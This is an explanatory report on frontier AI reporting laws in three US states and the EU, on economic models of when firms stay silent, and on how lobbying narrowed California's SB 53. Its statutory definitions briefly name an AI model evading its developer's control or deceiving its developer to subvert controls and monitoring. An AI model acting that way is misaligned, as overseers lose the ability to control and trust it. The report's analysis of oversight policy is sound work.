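# Designing AI incident and capability reporting rules that firms cannot empty of content

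## What frontier AI developers must report, and to whom

Laws now require companies that train the most capable AI models to tell governments, and in part the public, what their models can do and what has gone wrong with them. The European Union's requirements have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws that apply from 1 January 2027. Each is a *reporting rule*, meaning a law, regulation or binding code that requires a firm to disclose specified information to an authority or the public. The case for these rules is that a developer tests its models before anyone outside can use them and sees the records of how they fail, while a regulator without that information has little to act on.

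A reporting rule can fail even when everyone complies with it. *Strategic drafting* means wording a rule, or a report made under it, so that formal compliance reveals little. Suppose a bill requires developers to report any case in which a model breaks into a computer system without permission. Industry lawyers propose adding "and causes bodily injury", and the legislature agrees. A developer whose model breaks into a bank's network without injuring anyone no longer has to report it.

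Developers can also draft the report itself strategically, even under a sound rule. Suppose a developer must summarise its tests for biological danger, and runs ten. In nine, the model is of little use to a novice, but in the tenth it guides a novice through the hardest step of making a toxin. The developer writes that "across a broad range of evaluations, the model provided limited assistance on average", which is accurate but gives readers no sign of the tenth result.

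### Evaluations, frameworks and system cards

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, especially of dangerous abilities. Testers pick a task that stands in for the danger, such as breaking into a practice network or correcting a faulty laboratory procedure. They give the model instructions, software tools and a limit on time or attempts, score its output, and compare the score with a baseline, such as human experts' performance. The testers' choices affect the score, since a model will often do better with more attempts or more capable tools.

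A *safety framework*, which the American statutes call a "frontier AI framework", is a developer's standing policy on severe risks. It sets thresholds, such as a model giving a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will apply once a model reaches them. A *system card*, published with a particular model, describes that model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers were already producing both documents voluntarily when laws began to require them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state and international rules up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that the more demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

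### The three American state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The three laws share long identical passages, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as one regulatory template.

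The template applies to a *frontier developer*, a firm that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large* frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

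The duties turn on the idea of *catastrophic risk*. In all three statutes this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
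- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The statutes exclude some risks, including those from information already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form and those from lawful federal government activity.

A large frontier developer must publish its framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and incident response. The developer writes the framework itself and is legally required to follow it.

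When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer's report must include little more than contact details, the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. None of the statutes lists the tests a developer must run. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

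**What only the authorities see.** Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a *critical safety incident*. The statutes define this as any of four events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model), or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
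- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The report can be brief. The state forms cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model.

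Large developers have a separate duty to report on internal use, because a company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before selling it. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. SB 53 lets a developer set another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the state in writing, whereas under the RAISE Act the regulator must agree to a different schedule.

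In California, developers send both kinds of report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through the confidential portal on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which also accepts incident reports from members of the public. In New York, reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois they go to the state's emergency management agency. All three states exempt these reports from their public records laws. The public will learn of incidents through the agencies' annual reports, which will contain anonymised and aggregated information. The annual reports start in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by the beginning of 2029 in Illinois.

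All three statutes forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. They let a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

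The states differ most clearly in their deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident. New York gives them 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but counts only from the point of reasonable belief. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

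New York requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the company "approaches" each one. The RAISE Act also lets the new office write rules and consider further reporting requirements, including information on what followed an incident. SB 53 gives California's agencies no comparable power to add to what reports must contain, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered. New York and Illinois will both require large developers to file a statement of their ownership and contact points and to pay a share of the cost of running the law.

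Only Illinois requires an independent audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Illinois act also requires developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), most of the act's provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later.

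Only the state attorney general can sue over a missing report, a misleading statement or a breach of the framework. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. New York caps it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has the same caps as New York, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). These penalties apply to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents.

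### The European Union

The EU regulates the same companies through the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. Its strictest duties for model makers fall on providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It sets no revenue threshold. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition, or of learning that it will.

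Article 55 then obliges the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to secure the model against theft and attack. The provider must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, and to national authorities where appropriate. A *serious incident* under the Act is one that leads directly or indirectly to any of the following:

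- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to qualify, and so is an infrastructure failure in which nobody is hurt.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance by other means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

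Under that chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office its full safety framework and, for each model, a *model report* explaining the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for a first incident report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

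The public receives much less. Under the Code, signatories are expected to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The European authority gets a fuller account of a model than any American state agency routinely receives, but the public has a firmer right to a summary under the American statutes.

The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers of models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over these providers. The Commission can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

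| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Law** | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | AI Act, with Code of Practice |
| **Who is covered** | Developers above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| **Reported publicly** | Framework; transparency report with risk summaries | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of framework and model report where necessary |
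| **Reported confidentially** | Incidents; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk | Same | Same | Full framework, model report and serious incidents |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days by type of harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
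| **Independent audit** | None | None | Annual | None in the Act; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

The penalties differ more than they appear to in the table, because only the European maximum rises with a company's revenue. California can penalize a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue at most $1 million (0.005% of that revenue) for an unreported incident. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

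### Whether federal law has changed the picture

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no reporting rule for frontier developers and no statute that overrides the state ones, though several proposals would do both. A bipartisan House draft reported in June would let federal law displace state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Its provisions on frontier models closely track the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader text that included a duty of care for AI firms, a federal power to block unsafe models, and a clause overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 19 November, three House members released a further plan, which is an outline and not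 yet a bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note, but that opposition alone does not repeal state laws. The states have also prepared for a federal rule. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Developers may then follow the federal requirements instead, but breaching them violates SB 53. New York has the same arrangement but also requires a copy of each federal incident report. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits. These clauses would prevent a weaker federal rule from replacing the state requirements,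 as long as Congress left the states free to decide. They would not survive an express federal override, and SB 53 includes a provision that yields to one.

### Two older disclosure regimes

Long before the state AI laws, two areas of American law required firms to report facts they would rather keep private. In one of them, securities law, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires public companies to file annual and quarterly reports, and to report certain events, mostly within four business days. The Securities and Exchange Commission makes these filings public. Much of the system depends on *materiality*. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. The Supreme Court set out this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and extended it to securities fraud in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Under *Basic*, whether a possible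 future event is material depends on the balance of its probability and its magnitude. The Commission's Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements of material fact and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. Chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify the periodic reports, and investors who lose money can sue. The state AI laws also use the word "material" but give no such right to sue, and New York's expressly rules it out.

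Drug-trial law addresses a different problem, which is that companies may run many studies and publish only the flattering ones. The US National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, in 2000. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 made registration compulsory for most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest phase. The sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and state which outcomes it will measure and when. It must generally post results, including harms to participants, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. A federal rule that took effect in January 2017 extended the results requirement to trials of unapproved products and required sponsors to post the full protocol and statistical plan with the results. The statute set fines of up to $10,000 a day, since adjusted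 for inflation, and violators can also lose federal grants. The register therefore shows what a drug company planned to measure before it knew the results. The state AI laws require a developer to publish its thresholds in advance but not to register individual tests.

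## When silence gives a firm away, and when it does not

Outsiders can tell that results are missing when a drug company registers a trial and never posts them, but not when an AI developer runs an unregistered test and leaves it out of the system card. How much this matters depends on what readers conclude from silence. Economists who study this question start from a result called *unravelling*, which says that firms voluntarily disclose everything if readers treat silence as bad news. Where unravelling holds, a reporting rule adds little to a ban on lying.

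### How unravelling works

Suppose every developer tests its model and gets a safety score between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest and all scores are equally likely. Customers pay more for a model they believe is safer. A developer can publish its true score or say nothing, but it cannot lie.

If customers assumed that a silent developer had an average score, they would value its model at 0.5. Every developer with a score above 0.5 would then gain by publishing. Once they publish, the developers still silent all have scores below 0.5, and their average is 0.25. Those between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by publishing too, which lowers the average of the rest to 0.125. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

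Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller promises "at least six apples" on the label, the box must contain exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. A box with no label must be empty. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist that deals with each customer only once, and so has the strongest motive to mislead.

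Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer does best to adopt what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assume that the salesman withholds only unfavourable facts. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

The argument rests on four premises:

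- disclosure costs the firm nothing;
- readers can verify what the firm discloses;
- readers know that the firm has the information;
- readers draw the right conclusion from silence.

Each of them can fail for a frontier developer.

### Costs and unverifiable claims

Grossman distinguished the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, from a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to check. A developer's statement that its safeguards are robust resembles the doctor's claim. A firm with weak safeguards can make it as easily as a firm with strong ones, so readers learn nothing from it and have no reason to distrust a firm that leaves it out. A law against false statements does not help much, because a statement has to be fairly specific before anyone can prove it false.

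Grossman suggested that when nobody can verify a product's quality, a warranty could signal it instead. A carmaker cannot easily prove that it builds cars well, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down, and buyers will distrust a maker that offers less than full cover. Warranties are a weaker substitute for catastrophic risk, because the damages could exceed what a developer can pay and many of the victims would not be its customers.

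Costs break unravelling in a different way. In 1983 the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia analysed a firm that must bear a cost, *c*, whenever it discloses. As Smith sets out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, part of a Stanford course, the firm then discloses only results above a threshold *T*, where

T − c = the average of all results below T.

The left side is what a firm with a result of exactly *T* keeps after paying to disclose it. The right side is the result readers will assume if the firm stays silent. When all scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average below *T* is *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. A cost of 0.1 keeps the worst fifth of results hidden, and a cost of 0.5 or more ends disclosure. When the cost is 0.1, readers value every silent firm at 0.1, which is the true mean of the group, so they are right on average. But they cannot tell a firm that scored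 0.01 from one that scored 0.19, a difference that would matter a great deal to a safety regulator.

The cost may come from producing and checking the information, or from the damage done when competitors see it. Smith cites studies of companies that redacted contracts in their securities filings, and of managers who declined to give amounts, places and dates on calls with investors. Smith also notes a common criticism of the model, that it treats the cost as the same whatever the firm has to disclose. For an AI developer, the cost varies. A full account of a biological-weapons test might reveal testing methods to rivals or help a malicious user, while a bare statement that the test took place would do neither. Confidential reporting to an agency removes part of this cost, which is one argument for the confidential channels in the state laws.

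### Doubt about whether a result exists

Competitive harm cannot explain all corporate silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold facts, such as forecasts of annual earnings, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors do not know whether the manager has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality tests are occasionally inconclusive. If a test goes badly, the seller says nothing, and buyers cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive.

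Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed Dye's model further in 1988, and the safety-score example shows how it works. Let *p* be the probability that a developer has a result. A developer without one cannot prove that it has none. Suppose that developers with results stay silent whenever the score is below some threshold *x*. Silent developers are then of two kinds:

- Those with no result make up a share 1 − *p* of all developers. Readers know nothing about their models, so the best estimate of their scores is 1/2.
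- Those hiding a result make up a share *px*. Their scores lie between 0 and *x* and average *x*/2.

A rational reader who meets silence takes the weighted average of the two groups:

estimate = [(1 − p)/2 + px²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + px]

A developer whose score is exactly *x* must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent. Otherwise the threshold would lie somewhere else. Setting the estimate equal to *x* and multiplying out gives

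px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0,

and the positive solution is x = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Probability that the developer has a result | It hides scores below | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 (unravelling) | – |

If half of developers have a score to report, one with an alarming score of 0.05 can stay silent and have readers treat its model as if it had scored 0.41. Readers know that developers hide low scores, so they discount silence, but treating it as a zero would be unfair to developers that have no score to report.

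Even a little remaining doubt matters a good deal. Moving from 90% to 99% certainty lowers the threshold by 0.15, nearly as much as moving from 50% to 90%. Even when readers are 99% sure that a result exists, the worst 9% of results stay hidden, and governments wrote the reporting rules for these results. Innocent firms also lose when readers cannot tell whether a silent firm has a result. When readers are 90% sure that one exists, they value a developer without one at 0.24, though the fair estimate is 0.5. Such firms therefore have something to gain from a rule that lets them prove they are hiding nothing.

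Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, models investors who find out with some probability whether the firm has received information. As that probability rises, the threshold below which the firm withholds its information falls steadily, even if investors can't learn what the information is.

Real managers disclose more than these models predict. Smith cites estimates by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that the models cannot explain how often companies issue unfavourable forecasts. Managers probably do so partly because they want a reputation for candour and fear that shareholders will sue over late news. AI developers have less reason to fear lawsuits under the state laws, which give injured people no right to sue over a missing report.

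Smith suggests that Dye's model suits drug and biotechnology companies better than it suits earnings forecasts. Outsiders cannot predict when trial results will arrive, but few people would believe that a manager knows nothing about earnings. Capability evaluations include both kinds of case. When a developer releases its flagship model, readers can be fairly sure that it ran tests for biological and cyber risk, and a system card that omits them will look odd. Outsiders know much less about what the developer tested on a model it uses only internally, or how many times it repeated a test before publishing a score.

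Incidents are the hardest case because most of the time there is nothing to report. Suppose that 5 of 100 developers have a serious incident in some quarter and all 100 say nothing. A reader can infer only that each has a 5% chance of having had one. A developer that disclosed its incident would raise that figure to 100% for itself, so readers' suspicion of silence, however rational, gives it no reason to disclose. Market pressure therefore does almost nothing to make developers report incidents, though it can have some effect on whether they report test results.

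A related doubt is whether the buyer can tell how much the salesman knows. Milgrom acknowledged that in his proof the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested a model in which nobody could check how many pieces of data the salesman held, but did not develop it. He did analyse a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. In that case, the salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one presented.

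The buyer can make that correction only if they know how many facts there are. If every test of a model is equally likely to yield any score between 0 and 1, the best three scores will average about 0.67 when the developer runs five tests and 0.96 when it runs fifty. A buyer who sees three excellent scores but doesn't know the number of tests cannot tell whether the model is safe or the developer ran many tests and reported only the best results.

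### Readers who do not suspect silence

The models so far assume that readers reason well. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in the laboratory. In each round, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer the guess was to the number, while senders earned more the higher the guess was.

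Disclosure was free, and receivers knew that the sender had seen a number. The theory predicts complete unravelling, in which every sender with a 2 or more reveals it and receivers guess 1 when the sender stays silent. But a receiver who draws no conclusion from silence will guess 3, the middle of the range, and a sender facing such a receiver does better to hide a 2.

Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. The experimenters also asked participants what they expected of each other. Senders who expected generous guesses withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough, as both their guesses and their stated beliefs showed. The senders who hid low numbers had therefore judged their audience correctly rather than misunderstood the game.

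The receivers made their mistake when they lacked repeated feedback. This is some reason for optimism about specialist regulators, who may read many reports from the same developers and later learn what those reports left out. Members of the public who occasionally glance at a system card don't get that feedback. Even a regulator will learn slowly about rare events, and only if the truth eventually comes out. A guessing game for small stakes also differs from a professional's reading of a safety report, so the size of the effect may not be the same.

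Two further experiments more closely resemble reading a system card, which covers several dangers and reaches an audience that already has opinions about the developer. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose or withhold each of several attributes. They expected receivers to become more sceptical about whatever was missing, particularly if they disclosed only one attribute, but receivers did not. A developer that publishes detailed cybersecurity results and nothing on biology may therefore arouse less suspicion than it fears.

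Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, gave receivers a public signal that was correlated with the sender's private information. The more favourable the signal, the less senders disclosed and the more generously receivers interpreted silence. In some cases receivers ended up knowing less than they would have without the signal. The loss was greatest when the correlation was moderate, because the signal then shifted beliefs but was too noisy to replace the missing disclosure. A favourable score on a public benchmark could similarly make a firm's failure to publish a safety test of its AI model look less suspicious.

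### Removing the doubt first

A legislature can try to make any of the four premises hold. It can reduce the harm that disclosure does to firms by keeping reports confidential, make claims verifiable by requiring specific measurements, or appoint expert readers. But in Dye's model, even experts who reason perfectly and can verify every published result at no cost will miss the worst results if they do not know which results exist. A reporting rule will therefore probably do most good by first establishing which tests were run and which incidents occurred.

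The same doubt weakens enforcement. A mandate makes silence illegal rather than merely suspicious, but an authority cannot penalise an omission it never learns of. If California had a one-in-ten chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected fine would be at most $100,000.

A rule can remove doubt about what a developer's silence means with little burden. It can require the developer to notify an authority when it begins a specified test, before anyone knows the result, and to sign a quarterly statement listing its reportable incidents or confirming that it had none. Neither document needs to disclose a trade secret or a dangerous method. An honest developer can then distinguish itself from one that is hiding something, because the dishonest one would have to make a false statement where it could previously have said nothing. All three state laws already prohibit materially false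 statements about catastrophic risk.

If a firm must report something only when it exists, its silence is ambiguous. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries only of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a quarter without a summary could mean that the developer assessed nothing or that it did an assessment and didn't report it.

Notification that a test took place is not enough on its own. The receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues knew for certain that a number existed, and many still failed to treat silence as a warning. A rule that reveals the existence of a test should therefore also require developers to report the result, at least to an authority, so that disclosure does not depend on readers penalizing developers who withhold it. Such a rule also works only if developers do not respond by testing less.

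### The case against mandates

Some legal scholars doubt that governments should compel disclosure at all. In *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors* (1984), Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel applied the logic of unravelling to securities law. In their argument, investors assume the worst of a company that says little, so good companies that want to raise money disclose voluntarily and bad ones have to follow. The law then mainly needs to punish fraud. A mandate adds compliance costs and may demand information that nobody wants.

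Much of this argument already fails for frontier AI, where unravelling breaks down because outsiders often do not know what a developer has tested or what has gone wrong. In addition, some of what a firm loses by disclosing is a gain to others, as when a rival learns from its mistakes and avoids repeating them. The firm considers its own loss but not the gain to others, so it will disclose less than would be best overall. Easterbrook and Fischel themselves recognised that information about one company can benefit investors in others, and that companies may therefore produce too little of it.

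The argument also depends on an audience that can punish a silent firm by paying it less. Investors and customers can do this, but most of the people whom a catastrophe would injure are neither. A customer may even prefer the more dangerous model because it is more capable. Competition for customers might lead developers to reveal whatever customers care about, but that need not include the risk to everyone else.

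Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, criticized mandates for the opposite reason, that people do not use the information. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, on subjects from loans and surgery to car repairs and dog breeding. After surveying research on whether such rules work, they concluded that mandated disclosure regularly fails to improve decisions. A mandate succeeds only if lawmakers choose the right information, firms present it properly, and ordinary people read it, understand it and use it well, and these conditions are rarely all met. They added that disclosure can drive out better regulation.

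The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, a review of the book in which they expanded the argument, replies that they overreach and ignore many situations in which mandates seem to work. They also define their target more narrowly than their title suggests, as standard, pre-packaged information that a lawmaker thinks an individual needs to choose wisely, such as the terms of a mortgage. The main readers of an incident report are officials whose job is to read it, and journalists and researchers can study a system card on behalf of people who never will. So evidence that borrowers ignore loan documents does not show that a specialised agency will ignore a report of stolen model weights.

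The warning that disclosure displaces better regulation is harder to dismiss. Disclosure is an attractive compromise for a legislature that cannot agree on anything stronger, and the failure of the more demanding state proposals fits that pattern, although it does not prove displacement because those proposals might have failed anyway. But the value of a report depends on what its recipient can do about it. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Under the three state laws, a developer that accurately reports a grave danger and follows its own framework has met its main obligations, and the agency that receives the report has no comparable power under these laws to stop the model's use.

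## How firms narrow a reporting rule while it is being written

If a developer persuades legislators to leave an event out of a reporting rule, it has no need to hide the event, and nobody can later accuse it of an omission, because the law does not require a report. The best-documented example in AI law is California's SB 53, which a legislative committee analysed twice in eight weeks, before and after amendments narrowed it.

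### What SB 53 lost in the summer of 2025

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 relied on disclosure instead. The bill was most demanding in July 2025. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 16 July, sets out amendments that Wiener had accepted, most of which strengthened the bill. Amendments on 5 September removed many of these changes, along with parts of the original text. In its second analysis, dated 11 September, the committee listed the main changes and gave their purpose as "to address opposition concerns".

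The table compares the two versions. The July column includes the amendments that Wiener accepted that month.

| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model weights** | Report any unauthorised access, modification or theft | Report only if death or bodily injury results | Thefts that have not yet hurt anyone |
| **Loss of control** | Report if it causes death, injury or property loss | Report only death or bodily injury | Property losses too small to count as catastrophic |
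| **Deception of the developer** | Report any use of it to subvert controls, outside a test | Report only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Cases that the developer judges less serious |
| **Danger thresholds** | Report the first time a model crosses one | No such duty | Prompt notice of a new dangerous capability |
| **Risk from internal use** | Publish assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state | All of it, for the public; the full assessments, for the state |
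| **Risk assessments at release** | Publish results, the reasoning behind them and the limits of the assessments | Publish summaries of the assessments and results | Grounds for doubting the developer's conclusions |
| **Outside evaluators** | Publish their access, their independence and any limits on what they may disclose | Publish the extent of their involvement | Whether they were free to find and report problems |
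| **Safety framework** | Describe "in specific detail", including whether outsiders could reproduce the assessments | Describe how the developer "approaches" each topic | Test procedures and reproducibility |
| **Audits** | Annual from 2030, with a summary for the Attorney General | None | An outside check on the developer's account |

The change to the first row matters most for early warning. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. The July text would have required the developer to report the theft to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The final text requires no report until the theft leads to a death or injury, and by then the developer may have no way of knowing that its model was involved.

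Other edits narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, on which much of the law depends. The July version covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The September version covers only an attack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang uses a model to help shut down a hospital network but directs each step itself, the attack no longer counts, however great the damage. The July version also added up the harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the September version counts only the harm from a single incident. Ten linked thefts of $200 million each could have passed the $1 billion threshold under the July version but would not under the September one.

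The dropped audit requirement would have made auditors check compliance and identify any part of a developer's safety protocol that was too unclear for anyone to judge whether the developer had followed it. This was the bill's most direct defence against deliberately vague protocols, and nothing in the final law replaces it.

Not every change favoured large developers. The July text exempted firms with revenue of $100 million or less from all the reporting duties. The September text raised the threshold for the full duties to $500 million but required every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents. Maximum penalties fell for some violations and rose for others. The committee described the change as a reduction in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is accurate for a firm that repeatedly and knowingly creates a grave danger. But the July text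 had capped the fine for an unknowing and harmless violation at $10,000 and given first offenders 30 days to correct it. The September text applies the $1 million ceiling to every violation, according to severity, with no grace period, so a firm that files a document late could face a larger fine than under the July text.

### Who asked for the changes

The July analysis also prints a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. Several of their requests closely match what happened next:

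- They wanted developers to rely on existing model cards, with "only a high-level summary of evaluations" and a note of any third-party involvement. The September text asks for summaries and the extent of third-party involvement, and accepts a system card.
- They objected to describing safety measures "in detail", and the phrase disappeared. In September they thanked Wiener for the change.
- They criticised the words "assist in a cyberattack", "limited human intervention" and "scheme, or course of conduct". None of these survived.
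- They opposed letting the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covered. The September text removed that power.
- They wanted contractors removed from the definition of an employee in the whistleblower provisions. The final text leaves contractors out, and the committee noted that outside testers and auditors therefore lost protection.

The groups asked for, but did not get, at least 60 days to correct violations, more time to investigate incidents, and a clear exemption for models that other companies had modified. They also wanted the ban on false statements to cover only intentional or reckless ones. The legislature instead exempted statements that were both reasonable and in good faith, so a developer can still break the law by carelessly making a false statement.

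These matches are good evidence that the trade groups influenced the bill, but they do not show who wrote the new wording. Legislative staff may have drafted it themselves in response to complaints, and other people may have asked for the same changes in private. The public evidence is weakest for the most consequential edit. Nobody in the letters that the committee printed asked for a theft of model weights to be reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The trade groups asked more generally for a focus on "actual risks and harms" and for an end to "vague triggers". (A *trigger* is the condition that makes an event or test result reportable.)

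The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, asked Wiener for records of his contact with industry. He did not respond, and legislative officials refused to release the records. California's open-records law for the legislature exempts lawmakers' correspondence.

The committee acknowledged that the $100 million revenue threshold borrowed for the July amendments had recently appeared in a transparency proposal from Anthropic. Anthropic later supported the bill, and the Public Press found in state records that the company had spent $200,000 lobbying on it. Those records do not show which clauses the company wanted to change.

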